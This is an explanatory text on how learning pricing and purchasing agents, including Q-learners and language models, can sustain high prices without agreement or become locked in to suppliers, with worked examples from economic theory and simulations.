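# Tacit collusion and partner lock-in among learning agents that meet repeatedly

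## What tacit collusion and partner lock-in are

Firms increasingly leave pricing and purchasing to software, some of which learns from its own results instead of following fixed rules. Such programs often deal with the same parties repeatedly, which can lead to two outcomes that concern economists and regulators. Competing sellers may come to keep prices high without agreeing to (tacit collusion), and a buyer may settle on one supplier and stop looking at the others (partner lock-in).

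Suppose two online shops sell competing coffee machines. Each runs a program that resets its price every morning based on the other shop's last price and its own sales. After a year, both programs charge well above what competition would normally allow, although nobody instructed them to and they have never exchanged a message. Automated pricing of this sort is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by Chen, Mislove and Wilson in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing by 2015.

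Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders cardboard boxes every week. It tried three suppliers in its first months and has ordered from only one of them since. Another of the three has now cut its price below that supplier's, but the agent does not know this because it learns about a supplier only by ordering from it.

### Rivals and counterparties

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects a price cut to be punished. Any price above the competitive level is supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it. The coffee-machine story so far establishes only that prices are supracompetitive, not that expected punishment keeps them there.

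Loyalty means that an agent keeps choosing the same counterparty, or trading partner, when it is free to choose another. Loyalty can be wise or foolish. It becomes partner lock-in when a better counterparty is available but the agent doesn't switch because it has stopped trying others.

The word "partner" can mean a rival seller or the other side of a trade. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) compare pricing agents that keep one partner with agents that get a new one at intervals. Each partner is a rival seller, so the paper's findings about prices are not evidence on whether a buyer benefits from staying with its supplier.

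It also matters who chooses the partners. The two coffee shops face each other because of the market they are in, not because they chose to. This is partner persistence, a feature of the environment. A platform that decides which sellers face each other could replace it with rematching, usually at random. The box buyer, by contrast, chooses its supplier again each week. A buyer with only one possible supplier also has a persistent partner, but it would be odd to call that buyer loyal.

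Tacit collusion costs customers money, while lock-in costs the firm that owns the agent. Lock-in can also lead to high prices without collusion, because a supplier that notices a customer has stopped shopping around can raise its price to that customer even when its rivals are still competing.

### The standard pricing duopoly

Most experiments on learning sellers use the same small market model. Calvano and colleagues introduced it to this literature, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark. In the model, two firms sell similar products. In each round, both set a price at the same time, buyers respond, and each firm collects its profit. Economists call this kind of price-setting Bertrand competition, and a market with two sellers a duopoly.

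Buyers follow what economists call logit demand. Each buyer has three options: one firm's product, the other's, or nothing. Tastes differ from buyer to buyer, so a firm that shaves its price wins over some of its rival's customers and some people who would have bought nothing, but never the whole market at once. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices, firm 1 sells to the share

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

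of all potential buyers. Here $a$ is the quality of the products, set at 2. The number $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how far tastes differ; as it shrinks towards zero the products become interchangeable and the cheaper one takes everything. The last term in the denominator stands for buying nothing, with $a_0 = 0$. Without that option buyers would have to pay whatever the firms asked, and the best joint price would be infinite. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm earns $(p-1)$ times its share.

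When both firms charge the Nash price, 1.473, neither can gain by changing its own price alone if the game is played once. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximizes their joint profit. Each firm earns about 0.22 per potential buyer at the Nash price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. By the formula, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the share of people who buy nothing from about 6% to 27%, and those who still buy pay nearly a third more.

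Each firm has a reason to leave the monopoly price of 1.925. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the best one-round reply to a rival at that price at 1.66. A firm that makes this cut earns about 0.41 for the round instead of 0.34, and its rival's earnings drop to about 0.20. If the two firms then keep making their best replies to each other, prices fall to 1.473 and stay there.

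To place a result between the landmarks, researchers use the profit index

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm that the agents actually earn, $\pi^N$ the Nash profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Suppose both agents settle at a price of 1.70. Each then sells to 43% of potential buyers and earns $0.70 \times 0.435 \approx 0.304$. The index is $(0.304 - 0.223)/(0.3375 - 0.223) \approx 0.71$.

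| Both firms charge | Share of buyers per firm | Profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.55 |

This index is easy to misread in two ways. First, a price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices but captures 71% of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. Some studies report a price index instead, which would be 0.50 here, so the two figures should not be compared directly. Second, a negative $\Delta$ can mean either a price war or a price far too high. Agents that charge 2.50, as in the bottom row of the table, have a negative index because they lose so many buyers that they earn less than they would by competing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) therefore reports a price index alongside the profit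 index.

The Nash and monopoly prices also depend on the number of firms. That study uses four sellers, for which the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A price of 1.47 would therefore be fully competitive between two firms but clearly supracompetitive among four.

### Three kinds of learner

A Q-learner is a program that keeps a table. Each row is a situation, each column a possible price, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round and there are 15 possible prices, which makes $15 \times 15 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ cells. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

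$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{old estimate} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best estimate in the next situation}).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much a single round changes an estimate, and the discount factor $\delta$, 0.95 in the baseline, sets how much the future counts. Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$, a cell holds 5.00, this round earns the monopoly profit of 0.34, and the best cell in the next situation also holds 5.00. The new estimate is then about 5.01. If that profit continued forever, the right value would be 6.75, so the cell needs many visits to reach it. The program starts with no information about demand or its rival, including whether it has one.

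It is uncertain how closely any of this resembles commercial software. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because a few parameters describe it completely, and they concede that little is known about the programs firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning has no such table. Tran and Yu give small open models a plain-language description of the market and a record of recent rounds, and the model replies with a price and a short note to itself. During training, the model plays in groups of eight sessions that share the same random draws. Each price is credited with the profit from its own round plus discounted profits from later rounds. Training adjusts the model's weights to make replies that earned more than the group's average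 more likely and the rest less likely. In self-play, the rival is a copy of the model being trained.

The prompted language model has had general training but is not trained on the market. Its weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about this market is in the text it reads. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the design of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, which later studies copy. In every round the model receives a goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, the market data of the last 100 rounds, and the "plans and insights" it wrote the round before. It then reasons in writing, revises its plans and sets a price. Deleting the record would return the agent to its starting point. But it starts with whatever its training text contained about business, including price wars, and can begin setting sensible prices within a few rounds, whereas a Q-learner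 needs hundreds of thousands.

Some agents are hybrids. The main agents in Arslan and colleagues' work combine a small language model with a Q-learner's table, and the table affects the price far more than the model does.

### Exploration, and why it fades

A learner that always does what looks best so far will never find out that something else is better. To find out, it has to explore, which means trying actions or partners that do not look best. The programmer builds exploration into a Q-learner. With some probability $\varepsilon$ the program picks a price at random; otherwise it picks the price with the highest estimate in its table.

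Calvano and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ shrink over time as $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts rounds. At the value they study most closely, $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, the program still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% of the time after a million. The decline is useful because every random price lowers profit and makes it harder for the other learner to work out how its rival behaves. In their simulations the agents' behaviour settled only once exploration had nearly ended.

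Language models explore less deliberately. A model in training tries whatever replies its sampling produces, and as training favours some replies, the others become rarer. When all eight sessions in one of Tran and Yu's groups give the same reply, the model learns nothing from that group because there is nothing to compare. No schedule makes a prompted model experiment, though its instructions or its own reasoning may lead it to.

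Fading exploration affects both collusion and lock-in. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites work in which Q-learners that explored at a sufficiently high rate showed no collusion, though exploring that much would cost a firm profit. The link is more direct for the box buyer, because this type of learner updates its estimate only for the option it has just used. Suppose the favourite is worth 10 per order. The buyer rates another supplier at 6 after one late delivery, but that supplier's true worth has since risen to 12. With a learning rate of 0.15 and no weight on the future, the buyer must order from the neglected supplier seven times before its estimate passes 10. If it picks at random between the two in one order out of ten, that takes about 140 orders in total. If exploration ends sooner, the estimate stays below 10 permanently.

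### Why a high price or a loyal buyer proves little

Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion. Their best example is a study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners competed by choosing how much to produce. The learners produced less than the Nash quantity, which pushes prices up. The restriction was even larger among agents that had no memory of past rounds and cared only about current profit. Such agents cannot punish others or be deterred by punishment, so they seem to have restricted output because they learned their market badly, not because they colluded.

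High prices can arise by accident in other ways too. A revenue-management program that leaves competitors out of its demand estimates may underestimate how much demand falls when it raises its price. One untrained language model in Tran and Yu's tests priced far above the monopoly level, but it did not respond to its rival and earned only about an eighth of the Nash profit, so collusion is an unlikely explanation. The prices of learners that meet constantly may also drift upward together without any threat of retaliation.

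Calvano and colleagues think the cause of high prices matters even if customers pay the same either way, since firms would soon drop software that plainly fails to optimise, whereas high prices that rest on punishment can last. Tran and Yu add that an enforced cartel and a misreading of the market call for different remedies. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) accepts the distinction but still uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome, so a headline finding of collusion may show only that prices were above the competitive level. Establishing tacit collusion in the strict sense requires finding out how a rival would respond to a price cut.

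Loyalty can also arise without lock-in. The box buyer may return to its supplier because that supplier is the best of the three, because switching costs more than it saves, or because steady customers get their boxes first in a shortage. In each case, the order book would show only one supplier. Lock-in also requires that a better supplier was available on terms this buyer could have had, and that the buyer had stopped trying others. The cleanest test would be to improve a neglected supplier's offer and see whether the buyer ever finds out.

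### The kinds of evidence

Theory can establish which prices patient firms could sustain by threats and under what conditions a learner stops trying alternatives, but it rarely predicts where a particular pair of programs will end up. Simulations show where they end up and let researchers inspect every estimate, but the simulated markets are far simpler than real ones. Controlled experiments go further by changing one thing at a time. They force a price cut, hide a rival's prices, or replace an agent's partner. Their results hold for the agents and markets that the experimenters built.

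Market records and legal cases come from real markets, but the cause of a high price is hard to isolate in them because the software is usually secret and costs and demand change at the same time as prices. Laboratory markets with human players show how much of this behaviour people produce without any software, and a regulator needs that comparison before blaming the algorithm.

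## How theory explains high prices, with and without threats

In the standard duopoly, a firm at the monopoly price of 1.925 could earn more this round by charging 1.66. A theory of lasting high prices has to explain why the firm doesn't cut its price, or why it fails to notice that it could gain by doing so. The classic explanation is that its rival would retaliate and make the cut unprofitable. More recent work describes several ways to reach high prices without this threat, and these respond differently to changes in who meets whom or what the sellers can see.

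### When a price cut does not pay

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price, and each would answer any cut by charging the Nash price forever. Write $\pi^D$ for the profit a firm makes in the round when it cuts, and $\delta$ for the discount factor. A firm that never cuts earns $\pi^M$ every round, which is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. A firm that cuts earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ from then on. The cut does not pay if

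$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

For the standard duopoly, the three profits are $\pi^D = 0.4117$, $\pi^M = 0.3375$ and $\pi^N = 0.2230$, so the threshold is $0.0742/0.1887 \approx 0.39$.

This condition is easy to meet. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues use, a firm that never cuts its price earns 6.75 in discounted profit, while one that cuts earns 4.65. The punishment does not have to last forever, because one round at the Nash price costs the cheater about 0.11, more than the 0.07 it gained. Even if the rival took 18 rounds to notice the cut and then charged the Nash price for good, the cheater would still come out slightly behind. The threat is also credible, because the Nash price is the best reply to a rival that charges it, so neither firm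 gains by backing out.

Patient firms could keep prices high under this condition, but they don't have to. Charging the Nash price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the two firms are. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the general result, known as the folk theorem, that any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theory therefore allows the monopoly price, the Nash price and nearly everything between them.

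### Hidden prices, new rivals and shared markets

A threat to punish a price cut works only if the rival notices the cut. A seller that cannot see its rival's price has to infer a cut from its own sales. In the standard duopoly, a cut to 1.66 would reduce the other firm's share of buyers from 36% to 22%. That drop reveals the cut if demand is steady, but if demand fluctuates, the drop could also come from a temporary fall in demand.

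Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed what firms can do in that position. Their firms choose quantities and watch a noisy market price, but the logic carries over. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls low enough, keep it up for a fixed time, and then return to the high price. They must do this even though everyone knows that nobody has cheated, because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored low prices.

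Suppose a seller's sales look suspicious in one round out of twenty when its rival is honest, and in one round out of two when its rival cuts its price to 1.66. With a discount factor of 0.95, the prospect of a one-round price war costs a cheater about 0.05 on average, which is less than the 0.07 it gains by cheating. A two-round price war raises that cost to about 0.09, which is enough to deter cheating. The firms then spend roughly 9% of their time in price wars even though neither has cheated.

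So hiding prices does not by itself rule out threats, but to punish a price cut, a seller must track something that the cut would change. Arslan and colleagues hide rival prices from some of their agents and give the part of each agent that sets its price no other signal of a cut, so those agents cannot punish one.

New rivals also weaken the threat, because the seller that would have punished a price cut may be gone. Suppose a pair stays together from one round to the next with probability $s$, and a new rival knows nothing of the past. The punishment then lasts only as long as the pairing, and the condition becomes $\delta s \ge 0.39$. With $\delta = 0.95$, a 41% chance of staying together is enough. In the shuffled markets of Arslan and colleagues, a pairing lasts about 50 rounds on average, so $s$ is at least 0.98. By this arithmetic, they shuffle pairs far too rarely to make a price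 cut attractive to a patient seller whose rival can see the cut.

If sellers face a stranger every round, the victim of a price cut cannot punish the cheater directly. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that the whole population can punish the cheater instead. A seller that meets a price cut starts charging low prices to everyone it meets, and so do its later rivals, until high prices have disappeared. Suppose a platform randomly re-pairs four sellers each round. After the first cut, the cheater and its victim both charge low prices. With probability 1/3 they meet each other again; otherwise each of them spreads the low price to one of the other two. On average, it takes one and a half more rounds for the low price to reach all four, after which the cheater has no high-priced rivals left to undercut.

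Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that such contagion can work without extreme patience and survive a little noise. But each seller must be willing to undercut strangers who have done nothing wrong, and must expect everyone else to do the same. Larger pools also give a cheater more time before the undercutting spreads back to it. Contagion cannot start if the victim never learns of the cut, which is why Arslan and colleagues consider it impossible among their agents with hidden rivals.

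*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows that firms don't find it easier to collude just because they meet in several identical markets. They can punish a cheater in every market, but a firm that expects this will cheat in every market if it cheats at all. Doubling the number of markets therefore doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment, and the threshold stays at 0.39.

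Meeting in more than one market helps firms sustain high prices when the markets differ. Suppose two firms share one standard duopoly that will last and another that has only a 30% chance of surviving each round. In the fragile market alone, a price cut gains 0.07 and risks future profits worth only about 0.05, so the high price would collapse. In the lasting market, the future profits at risk are worth about 2.2, far more than is needed to deter a cut there. If a cut in either market ends the high price in both, the potential loss in the lasting market is large enough to deter cuts in the fragile one too. This assumes that something connects the two markets. A firm that runs a separate pricing program in each, with no access to the other market's history, has no way to respond in one market to a cut in the other.

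### Two learners whose estimates rise together

All these accounts assume sellers that look ahead. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) study learners that need not look ahead and keep no record of past prices. They call their mechanism spontaneous coupling.

In one example, two firms have no costs and can charge only 2 or 0.5. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and the cheaper firm gets all of it. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. The low price is better whatever the rival does, so a competent player would always choose it.

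Suppose two Q-learners, A and B, play this game with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on the future. Each updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Both have been charging 2 for some time. Earlier experiments with the low price, made while the rival was charging 2, have raised each learner's estimate for that price to 0.95. A then happens to try the low price again.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates for 2 and 0.5 | B's estimates for 2 and 0.5 |
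|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 (experiment) | 2 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.88 |

In round 1, B earns nothing at the high price of 2, so its estimate for 2 falls below its estimate for 0.5 and it switches. In round 2 the same thing happens to A. Both then charge 0.5 and earn 0.625 each time, which is less than they estimated, so they lower their estimates for 0.5 until the estimate for 2 is higher again. They return to 2 in the same round, and their estimates for 2 rise back towards 1.

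The error occurs in rounds 3 to 5. A firm that charged 2 in those rounds would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 should fall quickly. But neither firm charges 2, so the estimate stays at 0.90. Almost all of each learner's data on the high price comes from rounds when its rival charged it too.

B cuts its price in round 2 because its own estimate has dropped. It does not observe A's price, and neither is punishing the other. An observer who saw only the prices would still record a cut, a short price war and a return to the high price, much as Green and Porter would predict. Banchio and Mantegazza say the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a market where firms use punishments and cannot monitor each other perfectly.

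Enough exploration breaks the coupling. The proof uses a game in which two players each hold two dollars and may put them into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and then split equally. Each player always earns more by keeping the money. Q-learners that start with identical estimates can settle into a mostly cooperative pattern only if their exploration rate is below $1-\sqrt{(2-g)/g}$, which is two thirds for $g = 1.8$. Programmers typically set the exploration rate at 10% or less, so the condition for coupling is easy to meet.

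A less demanding way to prevent high prices is to have the learner update its estimates for all prices in every round, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners which update all their estimates at the same speed find the dominant price, if there is one. In a market with 100 possible prices and a cost of 2, such learners can settle only on 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost. Earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes produced high prices when the program updated its estimate for one price at a time, and competitive prices when it updated all of them.

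Coupling can also divide a market. In 18 of 50 simulated keyword auctions, two advertisers learned not to bid on each other's brand name, although bidding on everything was the dominant strategy. This raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

The exact results use a continuous-time approximation and assume that learners have symmetric starting points and explore equally often. Coupling also appeared in simulations with asymmetric starting points. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses numerical simulation for learners that explore at different rates.

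### A rival that reacts faster

High prices do not require mistakes either. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, consider two firms that both optimize correctly but change their prices at different speeds. Suppose firm 1 sets its price once a day and firm 2 every hour. Firm 2 always charges whatever maximizes its current profit given firm 1's price, which is written $R_2(p_1)$. Firm 1 knows this, and chooses its price to maximize

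$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_1(p_1,p_2) + \alpha\,\pi_1\big(p_1, R_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the part of the day after firm 2 has reacted. If customers arrive evenly, $\alpha$ is 23/24 here.

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary simultaneous pricing and both firms charge the Nash price. As $\alpha$ rises, cutting its price becomes less attractive to firm 1, because firm 2 will follow the cut within the hour, and raising it becomes more attractive, because firm 2 will follow part of the way up. In the standard duopoly with $\alpha$ close to 1, firm 1 charges about 1.64 and firm 2 about 1.55, against a Nash price of 1.473. Firm 1 earns 0.237 and firm 2 earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price. The profit index is 0.38, even though the firms have not colluded in any strict sense.

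*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes the slower firm as seeing a threat in its rival's ability to cut prices quickly. If this is a threat, it is an unusual one, because the fast firm gives up no profit to carry it out. The fast firm would respond the same way if it cared only about the current hour.

When both firms commit to programs that react to each other, prices can go higher still. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules can support even the monopoly price, and that the ordinary Nash price cannot arise in equilibrium if any firm's program responds to a rival's price. They also fitted a model in which firms update prices at different speeds to data from five online retailers of allergy medicine. In that model, average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than they would be with simultaneous pricing.

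Fast reactions raise the profit $\pi^N$ that firms earn when they merely compete, which makes a return to competition a milder punishment. The higher $\pi^N$ raises the threshold in the patience condition, so software that raises prices by reacting fast may make classic collusion slightly harder.

### A learner without regret

A related result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues concerns a large class of respectable algorithms. A no-regret learner guarantees that, over a long run, it does about as well as the best single price would have done against the same rival prices. If $p_t$ is its price in round $t$, $q_t$ its rival's price and $u$ its profit, then over $T$ rounds

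$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q_t) \;\ge\; \max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p,q_t) - r(T),$$

where the shortfall $r(T)$ becomes negligible per round as $T$ grows. This looks like a harmless property. Other researchers had even proposed a stricter version of it as a test of competitive behavior.

This market is simpler than the standard duopoly. Costs are zero, total demand is fixed, and the cheaper seller takes all of it. The monopoly price is 1, and on a grid of 100 prices, competitive prices are at most 0.02.

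If one seller uses a no-regret learner and the other, which the paper calls the optimizer, draws a random price between 0 and 1 in every round, the learner's best price is about one half. At that price, the learner sells half the time and earns 0.25 per round on average. The optimizer undercuts it in the remaining rounds at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 per round, averaged over all rounds. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, nearly nineteen times the highest competitive price, because of the optimizer's random prices, which don't respond to anything the learner does.

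The optimizer can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose its chance of charging more than $p$ is $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ from $1/e \approx 0.37$ up to just below 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and the optimizer can adjust its prices slightly to make the learner choose a price near the top. The optimizer undercuts the learner 63% of the time and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers now pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically on grids of up to 200 prices. For the general case, they prove only that if the optimizer earns at least as much as it would from random pricing, both sellers are guaranteed a fixed but small fraction of monopoly profit.

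The optimizer cannot threaten the learner, because its prices do not depend on anything the learner does. The learner's case is less clear, because if the optimizer moved to low prices for good, the learner would follow, and this makes low prices unattractive to the optimizer. But the learner would follow because low prices had become its best reply, whether or not this hurt anyone. That is not enforcement, which requires more than an ordinary best response.

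The outcome is also hard to dismiss as a failure to optimize. If the learner satisfies the stricter no-regret property, which applies separately to each price it has used, neither seller could gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had treated threats as what separates collusion from poor optimization, but this outcome involves neither threats nor poor optimization.

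The result depends on the two sellers being different. If both use mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret algorithm that favors whatever has done best on average so far, prices eventually become competitive. The proof's bound on the waiting time grows as $k^{3k}$ for a grid of $k$ prices, and with only 20 prices that factor is about $10^{78}$. Real convergence could be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it within the life of any market.

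### Two sellers, one model

*Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) considers two sellers that take price recommendations from the same language model. The model has some propensity to recommend high prices, and an "output fidelity" that measures how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

The two-price market above illustrates the idea, though the figures are not Cao and Hu's. In each round the shared model leans towards the high or the low price, and each seller's recommendation independently follows that lean with probability 0.95. If the model leans high half the time, the two sellers usually receive the same recommendation, and a seller earns about 0.91 on average when recommended the high price and 0.68 when recommended the low one. Retraining that rewards profitable recommendations will then push the model towards high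 prices, although either seller alone would still do better by undercutting.

If the model leans high only 5% of the time, most high recommendations are stray ones that meet a low price. High recommendations then earn 0.50, compared with 0.66 for low ones, so retraining pushes the model toward low prices. If recommendations follow the lean only 80% of the time, the low price earns more whatever the starting point.

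Cao and Hu prove that below a critical fidelity, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above it, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and the model's initial preference determines which one results. The collusive outcome still includes an occasional low recommendation, except at perfect fidelity, where any mixed starting point leads to full collusion. Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes a model that starts on the collusive side more likely to stay there, because it reduces the random variation that could move the model to the competitive side. It is somewhat worrying that firms would choose high fidelity for ordinary reasons, such as wanting reproducible output.

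The theory applies only if the developer retrains the model on what its recommendations earned. It does not describe a prompted model with fixed weights, except perhaps from one version to the next. But the broader concern about correlation does not depend on retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) finds in a formal model that consumers do worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated.

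### What shuffling partners or hiding prices should do

These accounts can all explain the same high price, but most imply different ways to lower it. The entries below follow from each account's assumptions, and the original papers mostly do not test them.

| Account | If a platform shuffles rivals | If sellers cannot see rival prices |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by the same rival | Weaker; gone if every round brings a stranger | Gone, unless own sales reveal a cut |
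| Punishment by the community | Can survive, most easily in a small pool | Gone, unless own sales reveal a cut |
| Punishment across markets | Weaker, unless the same firms still meet elsewhere | Gone, unless own sales reveal a cut |
| Spontaneous coupling | Weaker | Unchanged or stronger |
| Fast reaction | Unchanged if new rivals react as fast | Gone |
| No-regret learner and optimizer | Weaker in a large pool | Unchanged if the learner can work from its own profits |
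| Shared model | Unchanged if all sellers use it | Unchanged |

Shuffling partners should weaken coupling because two learners stay coupled only while they learn from the same run of prices. Arslan and colleagues drew this implication and tested it. Hiding prices may strengthen coupling, since a learner needs its rival's price to work out what its other prices would have earned, and that calculation removes the coupling. In the no-regret case, the optimizer prices high because the learner it faces would respond to a price cut by lowering its own price. In a large pool, each learner adapts to the average of many rivals, so one seller's cut hardly changes the others' prices and undercutting becomes worthwhile again.

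A high price that survives when sellers cannot detect price cuts, but falls when a platform shuffles the sellers, would therefore be hard to explain with any theory based on threats and would fit coupling well. It would not prove coupling, because shuffling also gives each learner more varied rivals to learn from, which could change its prices for reasons none of these theories covers.

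## How learning makes buyers loyal to sellers

Unlike a seller facing its rivals, a buyer can usually choose whom it deals with. A buyer that learns only from its own purchases can become loyal to one of two identical sellers and stay loyal for some time after the other has become better.

### Loyalty between identical sellers

Weisbuch, Kirman and Herreiner (1997) explain in *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships* how learning can make buyers loyal to sellers in a wholesale fish market. The sellers post no prices and the fish spoils quickly, so a buyer who spends the morning comparing stalls may go home with nothing. It makes sense for the buyer to rely on memories of past dealings with sellers instead.

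In their model, the buyer has an attachment $J$ to each seller and visits one seller a day. Every day all its attachments shrink by a fraction $\gamma$, which represents forgetting. The attachment to the seller it visited then grows by $\pi$, the profit the buyer made there. The next day it visits seller 1 with probability

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{\beta J_1}}{e^{\beta J_1}+e^{\beta J_2}}$$

and otherwise visits seller 2. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the buyer favours the larger attachment, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in a Q-learner's exploration schedule. At $\beta = 0$ the buyer picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, it comes closer to always picking its favourite.

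Suppose both sellers yield the same profit. In the long run, each attachment settles where forgetting balances new profit on average, so $\gamma J_1 = \pi P_1$ and $\gamma J_2 = \pi P_2$. Let $x = P_1 - P_2$ be the difference between the two visit shares. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $J_1 - J_2 = \pi x/\gamma$. The choice rule also implies $x = \tanh(\beta(J_1-J_2)/2)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with slope 1 and levels off at $-1$ and $1$. Putting the two together gives

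$$x = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta\pi x}{2\gamma}\right).$$

An even split, $x = 0$, always solves this equation, and it is the only solution if $\beta\pi/2\gamma$ is less than 1. If $\beta\pi/2\gamma$ is more than 1, two more solutions appear, one for loyalty to each seller, and the even split becomes unstable. The threshold is therefore $\beta = 2\gamma/\pi$.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\pi = 1$, the threshold for $\beta$ is 0.2. A buyer with $\beta = 0.15$ divides its visits evenly forever, while one with $\beta = 0.3$ ends up making about 93% of its visits to one seller. Loyalty rises abruptly above the threshold, and at $\beta = 0.22$ the favourite seller already gets about 75% of the visits.

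A small chance lead for one seller grows when $\beta$ is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below. When visits are even, both attachments are 5. Suppose a few chance visits push them to 5.5 and 4.5. The larger attachment then loses 0.55 a day to forgetting. With $\beta = 0.3$, the buyer visits that seller 57% of the time, which adds 0.57 a day on average, so the lead grows. With $\beta = 0.15$, the buyer visits that seller only 54% of the time, which adds 0.54, so the lead shrinks.

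Which seller gets this loyalty is a matter of luck, since neither has done anything to earn it. Higher profits make loyalty more likely, even when they rise equally at both sellers. If every visit earned 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and the buyer with $\beta = 0.15$ would also make 93% of its visits to one seller. A longer memory also makes loyalty more likely, while more sellers make it harder to develop. With $m$ identical sellers, buyers stop splitting their visits evenly when $\beta$ rises above $m\gamma/\pi$, which is 0.3 for three sellers in this example. By the same equations, loyalty that has already formed can survive down to a $\beta$ of about 0.275.

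The result depends on how the buyer treats a seller it has not visited. In this model, the buyer's attachment to an unvisited seller fades, as if the seller had offered nothing that day. Attachment therefore reflects how often the buyer has visited as well as how good the visits were. The Q-learners described earlier update their estimate of a seller only when they visit it. If such a learner kept trying two identical sellers, it would come to rate them equally. It can still become loyal if an early order goes badly and its exploration fades, as with the box buyer. Predicting whether a purchasing program will become loyal therefore requires knowing whether its ratings of unvisited sellers fade.

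Loyalty between equals can benefit both sides. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 30 buyers and three fish sellers, where each seller stocked what it had sold the day before. When the buyers shopped around, some found empty stalls while other sellers were left with unsold fish. In that case, buyers earned 88% of the possible profit and sellers earned 74%. When $\beta$ was twice the threshold, the buyers became loyal, the sellers learned how much to stock, and both sides earned nearly all of the possible profit.

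### Staying with a seller that has become worse

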